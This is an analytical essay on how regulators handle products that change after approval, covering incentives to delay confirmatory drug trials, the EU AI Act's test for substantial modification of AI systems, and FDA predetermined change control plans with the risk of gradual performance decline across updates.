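Early approval can make it profitable for a drug's maker to delay the confirmatory trial. Let *s* be a year's profit from selling the drug and *q* the probability that the trial will fail. Before approval, a year's delay costs the maker a year's profit if the trial succeeds, an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*s*. After approval, a year's delay costs no sales if the trial succeeds and brings in another year's profit if it fails, an expected gain of *qs*. If *q* is 40% and *s* is $500 million, the expected loss before approval is $300 million and the expected gain after it is $200 million.

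This leaves out the maker's reputation and any extra sales that a regular approval brings. But it fits *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which found that makers completed trials faster when the drug turned out to lengthen life. Trials that began before the accelerated approval also finished sooner. Patients also have little to gain from joining a trial, where they might receive the alternative, if they can get the drug from a doctor.

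If a regulator withdraws a drug, patients who believe it is helping them will object, and the maker has money for lawyers. Most of the people who would benefit from the withdrawal do not know that they would. Davis and colleagues think that regulators who fail to act usually have the means to do so but are unwilling to use them.

Congress nevertheless gave the FDA more authority in December 2022. The FDA may now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the agency generally takes this to mean that the trial is enrolling patients and has a realistic completion date, and that the maker's plans make timely completion likely. The FDA can also use a faster procedure to withdraw approval. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* lists four grounds for using it: the maker does not pursue the trial diligently,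 the trial fails to verify the benefit, other evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or the maker promotes the drug misleadingly.

The rule about starting early is probably the more valuable change, because it applies while delay still costs the maker money. It is too soon to measure the effect. The FDA issued draft guidance on the new powers in 2024 and had not published a final version by May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026). In September 2026, Hilzenrath (2026) reported in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many of the studies the FDA had ordered after approval were behind schedule or overdue. His investigation also covered devices and ordinary drug approvals, so it doesn't show whether the 2022 law is working.

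Eichler's small initial licence would also restore some of the lost incentive, although its authors argued for it on other grounds. Suppose the regulator caps early sales at a share *c* of what full approval would allow. A year's delay now earns the maker *qcs* if the drug is going to fail, but costs it (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)*s* in forgone growth if the drug works. Delay pays only when

$$c > 1 - q$$

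If the chance of failure is 40%, any cap below 60% of full sales gives the maker a reason to hurry. A maker almost certain of failure will stall under nearly any cap, so the regulator also needs a deadline.

### What carries over to AI

Much the same incentives apply to AI systems. Once the benefits agency is paying for the housing-support service, the provider gains little from a study that might end the contract. Surrogates are a problem here too. A provider can report how a model scored on old claims, much as a drug maker reports shrinking tumours, but after decades of comparing their surrogates with survival, cancer researchers have found only a weak to moderate link. An FDA for advanced AI models, which some people have proposed, would start with less evidence about its surrogates.

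The agency could get evidence faster than a cancer trial, which has to wait for deaths. It could send claims at random to the service or to a caseworker and have independent staff recheck a sample within weeks. Random assignment would avoid the weak observational evidence that was a problem in the European pilot. Such a trial works for common errors such as wrongful refusals, but a rare disaster might not turn up in any trial of reasonable size.

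The greatest difficulty is that the housing service changed models in its second month, whereas a drug stays the same throughout its trial. If one model wrongly refuses 2% of claims and its replacement 6%, a study that draws half its claims from each will give a rate of 4%, which is wrong for both models. The provider could freeze the version under study, but it would then fall behind changes in the law. Otherwise the provider has to record which version handled each claim and collect enough claims for each new version to give a clear result. Makers of AI medical devices can get some changes authorised beforehand, but authorisation isn't evidence of how the changed version performs.

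Recall is faster for software than for medicines. A provider that runs the service on its own servers can switch it off for everyone in an afternoon, or restore an earlier version if it kept a copy and its supplier still offers the old model. But a faster recall doesn't shorten the wait for evidence. Makena was on the market for twelve years, and eight of them passed before the trial reported, so an instant recall at that point would have prevented only the last four. An agency that uses the software may also resist a recall if it has since let its caseworkers go.

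A cap on early use should work better for software than for drugs. Davis and colleagues point out that doctors keep prescribing drugs outside their approved uses despite repeated warnings. A software provider can limit its service to two offices or a thousand claims a month and have the software enforce the limit, as long as the regulator can inspect the count.

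## When does European law treat a changed AI system as a new one?

The provider of the housing-support service did a new assessment when it turned the service into an agent in October, but not when the model changed in February. Whether it needed one in February depends on what the AI Act means by a *substantial modification*, the kind of change that makes a system legally new.

### The test in the text of the Act

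Article 3(23), which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces on its AI Act website, concerns changes made after a system is on the market or in service. Such a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it also affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. If *F* means that the provider foresaw the change, *C* that it affects compliance and *P* that it alters the purpose, the test is

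$$S = \neg F \land (C \lor P)$$

On a literal reading, a foreseen change is never substantial, however much it alters the system. The requirements behind *C* cover risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A deployer could therefore affect compliance without changing the software, for instance by removing a human check.

The legislators' explanation, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. On this point it is stricter than the definition, which requires that the change actually affect compliance. Recitals guide interpretation but do not override the articles, so a provider whose tests show no difference after a change of operating system has a reasonable case for continuing without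 a new assessment, and would be wise to keep the test results.

Neither text states that the change has to be for the worse. The concept comes from general EU product law, which the Commission explains in its Blue Guide. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, sets out the guide's criteria. The product's performance, purpose or type must have changed in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and the change must also create a different hazard or increase the level of risk. An upgrade that makes a model more accurate for everyone would probably not count as substantial under the Blue Guide, but it could under a literal reading of Article 3(23). Under the guide, a provider also need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. But the guide does not bind a court.

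Article 43(4) contains the duty to reassess and an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes from this learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must also stay within the limits of the risk assessment, because those that exceed them may create risks that nobody examined.

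The recital describes learning as a system "automatically adapting" how it works. A provider whose engineers retrain its model every quarter does not clearly qualify, because the engineers make the change. That provider has to rely on the general words "foreseen or planned", which do not expressly require it to have assessed the effects. The Act is therefore more explicit about what a provider must show for a continuously learning system than for a regularly retrained one, although both can change by the same amount over a year.

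Even planned learning can go wrong if a system learns from its own mistakes. Suppose the housing service wrongly recommends a refusal and a hurried caseworker accepts it. The September learning function may record the refusal as a correct answer, leading the system to recommend more like it. Article 15(4) requires the developers of a high-risk system that keeps learning to eliminate the risk of this kind of feedback loop or reduce it as far as possible, and to deal with any loop that remains. Article 72 requires the provider to use data on actual use to check whether the system still complies. Caseworkers' acceptance of recommendations would not reveal the loop, so the provider also needs independent checks or the results of appeals.

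Under Article 25, a deployer or anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system. If the benefits agency's shorter deadline in April counted as a substantial modification, the agency would have to assess a system it did not build. The amended article therefore requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the maximum fine for not cooperating at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

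### A recruitment tool and its variants

In one of CERRE's cases, a retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants against a profile for entry-level shop work, and the vendor has assessed it for that purpose. The personnel department later uses the system to judge existing employees for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the model was not trained or validated on, and adds a feature that analyses videos from candidates and recommends whether they suit the position.

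The test works well here. The system's purpose has changed from one use on the Act's high-risk list to another, and the new data and video feature may also affect its accuracy. CERRE considers the change likely to be substantial unless the first assessment anticipated it, so the retailer becomes the provider only if the vendor had not planned for the change. Four milder changes are harder to classify.

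| Change | Who makes it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises | Retailer | Whether wider use is a change to the system at all |
| Routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications | Retailer | Whether the vendor planned it and set limits |
| Different scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer | Which settings the vendor assessed |
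| A newer general-purpose model under the tool | Vendor | Whether a plan can cover a model that does not exist yet |

The definition requires a change to the system, and the retailer has changed only how it uses the tool. Using it for every job does look like a new purpose, since the vendor assessed it for shop work. The retailer may have broken its duty under Article 26 to follow the instructions for use, but that would not make it the provider. If a regulator accepted wider use as a change, it would still have to decide whether hiring accountants is a different purpose from hiring shop assistants, since both are recruitment. CERRE wants guidance on how far a purpose can expand within one listed use.

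Routine retraining is the easiest of the four to plan because the vendor knows what kind of data to expect and when. Its effects may still differ between demographic groups. A good plan would state the largest acceptable gap in error rates between groups and what the retailer must do if a new version exceeds it. Without such a plan, even a slight shift raises the question of whether it "affects" compliance, and the Act sets no numerical threshold.

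The vendor supplied the controls for weights and cut-offs, so it must have expected customers to use them, though perhaps not at every setting. If it tested cut-offs between 60 and 80 points and the retailer chooses 40, its tests don't cover that setting. The sensible reading is that a vendor foresees only the settings it has assessed, and it can block the others in the interface.

A vendor can plan to adopt newer models as they appear and commit to tests that each must pass, but it cannot test next year's model in advance, so it foresees the replacement without knowing what the replacement will do. In CERRE's variant, the new model significantly affects predictive accuracy, so the replacement is hard to defend as routine unless the plan set a limit and the model stayed within it. By the same reasoning, the housing service's February change needed a new assessment unless the provider had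 planned for a new model, because treating unsigned letters as missing evidence changed which claims the service got right.

A careful vendor might first try the new model on a random share of live applicants. CERRE points out that the law could treat this trial either as research on a future version or as deployment of a modified one. The Act's exemption for research and development before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 separately allows such testing for high-risk systems, with a written plan, registration, official oversight and informed consent. It is less clear whether this applies to a new version of a product already on sale, because the article refers to tests before a system is placed on the market. If the trial counts as deployment, the vendor may need the new assessment before it can collect evidence on how well the new model works.

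### A hospital update that degrades other systems

The other main case in CERRE's paper involves four systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own conformity assessment. Before surgery, the first estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications. Its score goes to a second system, which suggests anaesthetic doses during the operation, and to a third, which monitors the patient for deterioration on the ward afterwards. The ward monitor sets tighter alarm limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, to spare nurses false alarms. A fourth system uses the monitor's output when allocating beds.

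The maker of the risk score recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. A change plan declared in advance covers the update, so the modification is clearly not substantial under the test.

But suppose the old version rated too many elderly patients as high-risk, and the update moves some of them into the low-risk group. The ward monitor now gives them looser alarm limits. Its maker had validated those limits on patients the old version rated as low-risk, who were mostly younger, and an elderly patient may need an alarm sooner. The monitor may miss more cases of deterioration, and the bed system may then send patients to an ordinary ward when they need intensive care.

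Nobody has changed the ward monitor, so Article 3(23) does not apply. The monitor may still have stopped meeting the accuracy requirement, for which its maker remains responsible. Under Article 72, the maker must monitor, where relevant, how the system interacts with other AI systems. But the maker may not know about the update. It sees a rise in missed alarms at one hospital only if the hospital reports them, and even then it has no obvious reason to suspect another company's product.

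The Act does little to ensure that the right company learns of a modification. CERRE finds it largely silent on how firms should notify each other. Article 25(4) requires written agreements with suppliers, but these may not help here, because the hospital connected the systems and the two makers may have no contract with each other. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification extend to interconnected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This might help when each part looks harmless separately, but all four hospital systems are already high-risk, so classification does not settle who should recheck the chain.

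Only the hospital knows how the systems fit together. Its contracts could require notice of updates, and before accepting an update it could test the ward monitor with the new scores on past patients' records. The maker of the risk score could also include known users of the score in its change plan. These precautions are a small burden compared with a missed emergency, but the definition of substantial modification gives nobody a reason to take them.

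### Changing a general-purpose model

A firm that further trains someone else's general-purpose model may become the provider of a new model. Whether it has become the provider of a high-risk system is a separate question. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act does not define how much modification creates a new model, and that the Commission tried to clarify this in guidelines in July 2025.

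The guidelines look for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They assume one when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. If *M* is the compute for the modification and *T* the compute for the original training, the modifier becomes the provider when

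$$M > \tfrac{1}{3}T$$

A modifier often cannot find out or estimate *T*. According to the law firm Freshfields, the modifier should then use a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>) for any other general-purpose model.

This rule is easier to apply than the test for high-risk systems because it uses a number, but that number measures the effort behind a change rather than its effect. A firm can alter a model's behaviour considerably with far less training than the original took, and can steer it with prompts without any training.

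Article 25 covers some of those cheaper changes because it applies when a system's intended purpose changes. In CERRE's example, a company sends a general chat system a job description and a batch of CVs, with a prompt template that asks for a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system even though it has not altered the model. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider if it gives all its staff a general assistant and some people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. If it does, many ordinary employers would become providers. The assistant also has no initial conformity assessment to compare the new use against, and the problem is greater if an agent starts doing such work without anyone having decided that it should.

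### When the test begins to apply

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, which include recruitment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

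A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This rule applies to a type and model rather than to each copy, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can still sell the same design to new customers in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so launching early could have delayed the benefits agency's compliance by at most a few years.

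Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change of this kind as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Replacing the model in an old recruitment tool could therefore bring the tool under the high-risk requirements for the first time. This gives the vendor a reason to keep an ageing model, even when a replacement would be fairer to applicants. Legal 500 warns companies considering an early launch that a later design change will end the exemption, but the exemption may still be worth having for makers of products that change little.

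Providers also still lack official guidance on when a modification counts as substantial. Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* says the definition is vague and creates uncertainty for businesses. The Commission's work programme, reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, promised guidelines on substantial modification in 2026, but searches that autumn did not find them. The related guidelines on high-risk classification were still a draft on 20 November, according to Legal 500. Guidance on the post-market monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk obligations apply.

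CERRE suggests that the Commission publish examples of changes that do and do not qualify, like those in EU guidance on medical-device software. It also recommends following draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Under that draft, a firm asks whether an update introduces new ways to attack the product, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. For the recruitment tool, a firm could similarly ask whether an update creates a new way to reject a suitable applicant. An engineer could answer that more easily than whether the update "affects compliance".

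### How broadly to define the first assessment

Since a foreseen change cannot be substantial, providers have a reason to foresee as many changes as possible. Suppose a vendor expects six changes a year that a narrow assessment would not cover, and each reassessment would cost €50,000. Tests that bring those changes within the original assessment would save the vendor money if they cost less than €300,000 a year. This would be a good result, because the vendor would study the changes before making them. But if one sentence in the documentation, such as "the provider may replace the underlying model", has the same legal effect, the vendor will write the sentence and skip the tests.

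Vendors have the opposite incentive for changes that their customers make. A broad purpose obliges the vendor to show that the tool works for every kind of job, whereas under a narrow one, a retailer that reconfigures the tool for promotions becomes the provider and takes over the assessment. A vendor therefore keeps its costs lowest by foreseeing nearly every change it might make itself and very few that its customers might make. CERRE recognises that the choice of scope distributes the burden of reassessment between the firms involved. The retailer is usually the least able to do the reassessment because it has neither the training data nor the engineers, although it can negotiate the scope before it buys.

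The law offers some protection against empty plans. Article 43(4) requires the provider of a learning system to have assessed the changes it says it planned, and a court could well read the same condition into "foreseen" for other systems. A regulator who read it this way would ask for the tests behind each planned change and the limits on its effects. A provider could then still rely on an honest broad plan, but not on a vague one. For most of the listed uses, however, the provider does its own conformity assessment, so no outsider reads the plan before the system goes on sale. An authority may first see it after something has gone wrong.

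Small planned changes can also add up. For example, a plan might allow the tool's rejection rate for suitable applicants over fifty to rise by up to half a percentage point per update. If each monthly retraining raises the rate by a quarter of a point, every update passes, but the rate rises by three points in a year. Comparing each version only with the previous one will not reveal this cumulative increase. The plan should compare each version with the one the provider originally assessed. This also fits Article 3(23) better, because its definition uses the initial conformity assessment as the reference point.

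CERRE proposes that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. Routine changes would otherwise stay outside the regime, so that providers are not discouraged from improving their systems by the fear of reassessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the paper's series, and they would benefit from a lenient reading of the rules, although CERRE states that the views are the author's own. The proposal is more persuasive because the periodic check would cost such firms money. A yearly comparison with the assessed version would be a modest burden for a provider that keeps its old models and test cases. Without those records, a provider will struggle to show that its changes were ever within the plan.

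## Can a regulator approve changes before they are made?

Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems can plan future changes without outside review of the plan before the product goes on sale. In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can submit its plan for future changes, which the FDA calls a *predetermined change control plan*, together with the device. If the agency authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without applying again.

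The FDA used to authorise only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same once on sale. A maker generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can easily do that. The agency proposed change plans in a discussion paper in 2019, and in December 2022 Congress added them to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as section 515C. Under that section, a maker needs no new application for a change consistent with an approved plan. The FDA may require a plan to include instructions for users, performance requirements for the changes, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended.

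The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what the agency expects in a plan. The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the agency's summary of the 2025 version lists the same three parts of a plan. The guidance is not binding, but a maker must follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. If the maker makes a significant change outside the plan without permission, the FDA can seek to seize the product or stop its sale. The EU AI Act also has an exception for predetermined changes, but it does not specify how much detail a provider must give. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes the FDA's plan as the most developed model available.

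### What the maker has to write down

The first part, the *description of modifications*, lists each change, the reason for it and its expected effect on performance. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A maker might plan to improve accuracy by retraining on more data of the same kind, to let the device accept images from another brand of scanner, or to adapt the device to a subgroup of its existing patients once there is enough data on them.

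The second part, the *modification protocol*, describes how the maker will carry out and check each change. The maker first explains how it will collect new cases and divide them into training data, tuning data for choosing between candidate models, and test data for measuring the result. The developers must not see the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The maker must also state how it will establish the right answer for each case, for example by having several clinicians read the same scan.

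The protocol then lists which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or a measured drift. Adaptive pathways use similar triggers, but here the maker monitors the signpost. For the performance evaluation, the maker chooses its measures, statistical tests and pass marks before it has any results. It compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent previous version. The update procedure explains how the maker will deliver the software, what it will tell users, and how it will monitor the device afterwards. The FDA also asks whether the maker has a plan for restoring an earlier version.

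In the third part, the *impact assessment*, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device. It also considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. But a plan written by the housing-support service's provider might have missed the effect of April's shorter deadline, because the agency made that change.

The maker produces much the same evidence for a planned change as it would for a new application, but keeps it in its own files. The FDA does not intend to review these changes again. If the maker later files another application, it should summarize the changes made so far. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the maker's internal quality controls. For devices that go through premarket approval, the strictest route, the FDA must refuse a plan if those controls do not meet its manufacturing rules.

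### Automatic updates and changes at one hospital

A plan has to state whether each update is manual or automatic. In a manual update, a person reviews the new version or decides to release it, while in an automatic update, software makes the change by itself, as in continuous learning. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the final guidance recommends clear "guardrails" on how far such updates can go. In all of the FDA's worked examples, the maker retrains the model.

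The plan must also distinguish global changes, which go to every copy of the device, from local ones made for a particular hospital or patient. In one FDA example, the maker of a program that recommends ventilator settings retrains the model for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only at the hospitals concerned. For a local change, the maker has to describe the local conditions that justify it.

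Local changes are harder to test because one hospital has fewer patients. Suppose that a device has a sensitivity *s* of 90%, meaning that it finds 90% of the patients who have the condition. If the maker measures this on *n* such patients, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

With 50 patients, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. The maker would need about 3,500 to reduce it to one point. Running the old and new versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but a small hospital may still not be able to tell whether its own version has become slightly worse. The learning function that the housing service switched on in September was automatic and local, so it would have been among the hardest changes to put in a plan.

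### Changes that do not qualify

A planned change must keep the device's intended use. The FDA also expects most planned changes to keep the device's *indications*, the conditions and patients for which it is authorised, because it is hard to judge in advance whether the device would be safe for other conditions or patients. It allows a few exceptions, such as changing the indications to name another device that works with the first.

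In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, the maker of a program that analyses skin lesions can extend it to a new smartphone if the camera meets the minimum specification in the plan. The maker cannot switch to a thermal camera that the plan does not mention, or start selling a program meant for doctors directly to patients. In another case, the maker of a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes trains it to find collapsed lungs as well. The maker needs a new authorisation for this, even though the program finds them just as accurately.

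Advance approval also doesn't cover a listed change if the maker tests it differently from the way it planned. In a second version of the ventilator example, the maker retrains the model as planned but must apply again because it has to use another method to establish the right answers to test it against.

If a new version fails its test, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. Baumhardt (*Small Change*, 2025) points out that the final guidance applies this rule only to an "unresolvable" failure. If the maker investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, it may test again. This is reasonable if, for example, a technician loaded the wrong images. But the maker runs the investigation itself and wants the update to pass.

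Repeated attempts can get a bad update approved even when everyone is honest. Suppose a test wrongly passes one bad update in twenty, and a maker tries ten bad updates in separate tests. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. The FDA asks makers how they will avoid overfitting to test data they reuse, but it does not suggest a maximum number of attempts.

### Two updates to a patient monitor

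Another of the FDA's examples is an intensive care program that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity falls no more than a fixed margin below that of the original device. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but if the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points, the retrained model must detect at least 88%.

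The maker collects the data, retrains the model and runs the tests in its protocol. False alarms fall significantly. The new version detects 89% of episodes, and the maker has enough cases to be confident that the true figure is above 88%. It updates the label, informs the hospitals and files the results, but doesn't need to apply to the FDA.

The maker retrains the model again. Sensitivity and false alarms stay the same, but the maker notices that the program can now predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan does not cover such a claim or include a method for testing it, so the maker needs a new authorisation. The maker's existing tests were designed only for detection. A study of predictions also has to account for nurses who act on an early warning and might prevent the episode, which can make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

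### How small losses add up

The two-point margin in this example is a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss of performance that still counts as acceptable. Regulators allow one because no study can prove that two versions are exactly equal, and because a small loss on one measure may be worth a large gain on another. Over many updates, though, such losses can add up, as they could in the recruitment tool's monthly retraining. Let *s*<sub>0</sub> be the original sensitivity and *ε* the margin. If the maker compares each version only with the one before, then after *n* updates the only guarantee is

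$$s_n \geq s_0 - n\varepsilon$$

If the device starts with a sensitivity of 90% and each update can pass while being up to one percentage point worse than the previous version, ten updates can lower its sensitivity to 80%. It would then miss 200 of every 1,000 patients with the disease instead of 100. The same gradual decline can happen with drugs when each new one only has to be nearly as good as the last, and drug researchers call it "bio-creep".

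Ten losses of a full point are the worst case. A test with the usual 5% error rate would stop most updates that lose the whole margin, so a real decline would more likely come from a larger number of smaller losses. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates such losses to see which approval policies would prevent them.

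Feng and colleagues simulated a maker that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic program. An update is acceptable if it improves sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients the program correctly clears) and worsens neither by more than five points. They compared six policies and ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

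| Approval policy | Updates get steadily worse | Updates get better, then alternate | Maker retrains on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with earlier approved versions and cap expected bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |
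| The same, but with more room for error after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% |

In the first setting, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated with each version. Any single update looked like a fair trade. A regulator that compared each proposed version with the current one approved about nine updates, and the device ended up worse on both measures. Comparing each version with the original instead prevented nearly all of this decline.

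In the second setting, comparing updates with the original version worked poorly. The maker's versions improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. Once the device had improved, almost any version could beat the mediocre original, so the regulator approved about 42 updates, many of which made the device worse. Comparing with the latest version worked well here. Each of the simple comparisons failed in the setting where the other succeeded, and a regulator doesn't know beforehand which setting it is in.

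The last two policies did well in both. They compare a new version with several earlier approved ones, and they address the problem of repeated attempts by limiting mistakes across the whole series of tests. The stricter policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals to at most 0.2 in a window of fifteen rounds.

This caution delays good updates. When the maker retrained on growing data, sensitivity over the whole period averaged 82.5% under the two careful policies, compared with 92.2% when the regulator approved everything. Forbidding updates was far worse, at 57.4%, because the first version had learned from very few patients.

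The simulations assume that the maker has representative data and can learn the right answers, and most also assume that the patients do not change. In a test where which of two versions was better kept changing, the stricter policy averaged 68.7%, against 71.2% for a device that was never updated. Feng and colleagues also doubt that an automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. CERRE's proposal for a periodic check on minor updates in Europe is similar, although it starts from a legal problem rather than a statistical one.

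### Which version should be the baseline?

The FDA's recommendation to test against both the original and the latest version prevents the fall from 90% to 80%. With a one-point margin for each comparison, sensitivity must satisfy

$$s_n \geq \max(s_0,\, s_{n-1}) - \varepsilon$$

and therefore cannot go below 89%. But a device that has improved can still lose its gains. Suppose that good updates raise sensitivity from 90% to 97%, and that each of the next eight loses one point. The device is back at 89%, and every update has passed both comparisons. If the maker also had to compare each version with the best one so far, the limit would be 96%.

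A plan can include that third comparison, and an FDA reviewer could ask for it. The maker would have to keep the best version working and run it on current cases, since a score from three years ago may reflect easier patients. The rule might occasionally block a useful update that gives up some sensitivity for far fewer false alarms. The maker could then apply to the FDA in the ordinary way, which seems right for a deliberate trade-off of that size.

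Under the 510(k) route, a maker can get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already authorised. If the older device has changed under a plan, section 515C requires the maker of the new device to compare it with the version that the FDA cleared before those changes. The maker can use the modified version for comparison only if the FDA has cleared it in a later application. Without this rule, small losses in one company's product could lower the standard for the next company's.

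The maker of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has used its plan to make an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. For subgroups of patients, the maker compared the new version's results with those of the previous version. This comparison is a sound way to check one update, but if the maker relied on it for a long series of updates, performance in a subgroup could slip a little each time.

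The baseline for an update may also lack evidence of clinical benefit. HealthDay (2026) reports a study by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who found that only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. For the rest, a successful comparison can show that an update is about as accurate as the original, but not that either version improves patients' health.

### How many devices have a plan?

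Predetermined change control plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had plans. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. The FDA published its final guidance only in December of that year, so most of these makers had to work from the draft. But Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that most makers still do not use the plans, which they call a "missed opportunity", as reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

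Some makers probably don't need a plan because they do not intend to retrain their models. Others may find the plans too much work. Ropes & Gray points out that a maker must do a great deal before authorisation without knowing whether its updates will reach the market sooner. The firm also worries that the FDA's habit of settling important questions company by company could lead to inconsistent answers and put some makers off. Baumhardt considers it unfortunate that a maker cannot add its first plan through a "special" 510(k), a submission type for certain changes to its own device. Both firms advise device makers, so they have reason to want an easier procedure, but their explanations fit the low numbers.

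Asking for a plan adds little risk that the FDA will refuse the device itself. If the maker and the FDA cannot agree on the plan, the maker can withdraw it and the FDA can still authorise the device.

The public sees only part of a plan. The FDA recommends that its published summary of a device describe the planned changes, the tests, the pass marks and how users will hear about updates, but makers can leave out trade secrets. The label should state that the device has a plan and, after an update, summarise its current performance, though the maker keeps the full test results.

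Existing summaries often give outsiders too little information. Of the 168 devices from 2024, fewer than half had a summary that reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the data, and only 15.5% had one that reported race or ethnicity. Readers who don't know who was in the original test can hardly judge whether an update has made the device worse for a particular group.

### Devices that generate text

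The draft guidance covered machine learning, and the final version covers all AI-enabled devices. The FDA defines AI broadly enough to include a language model that writes medical recommendations, but the 2024 guidance has no separate rules for generative devices. The FDA acknowledges that it tailored many of its recommendations to machine learning, the type of AI involved in most of the plans it had reviewed. None of the guidance's six worked examples involves a device that writes free text. The agency held advisory committee meetings on generative devices in November 2024 and on generative mental-health devices in November 2025.

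A generative device must therefore meet the same conditions as a patient monitor. Its maker must list specific changes, test each one and stay within the intended use. For example, a program might draft radiology reports with a language model rented from a large developer. The maker could plan to train it on more chest X-rays, then have radiologists count the errors in a sample of reports.

Replacing the language model is much harder to plan. The new model may phrase findings differently, leave out things that the old one mentioned, or start to recommend treatment, which would be a new use. In the feeding-tube example, the maker chose to train the program to find collapsed lungs, so it knew that it had to apply. Here the maker might not notice the new use, because nobody at the company decided to add it. The maker could plan limits on what the program may write, such as a filter that blocks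 treatment advice, and test that filter with every new model. This approach will not work for a system that modifies itself without any fixed limits.

Measuring a gradual decline is also harder. A patient monitor either detects an episode or misses it, but a report can be right about nine findings and wrong about the tenth. The maker would need many measures, and a rule against decline on any of them would stop good updates as well as bad ones. If a harmless update has a 95% chance of passing each of twenty independent checks, its chance of passing all twenty is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. This gives makers a reason to propose fewer checks, so the FDA would need to decide which ones are essential before it authorises the plan.

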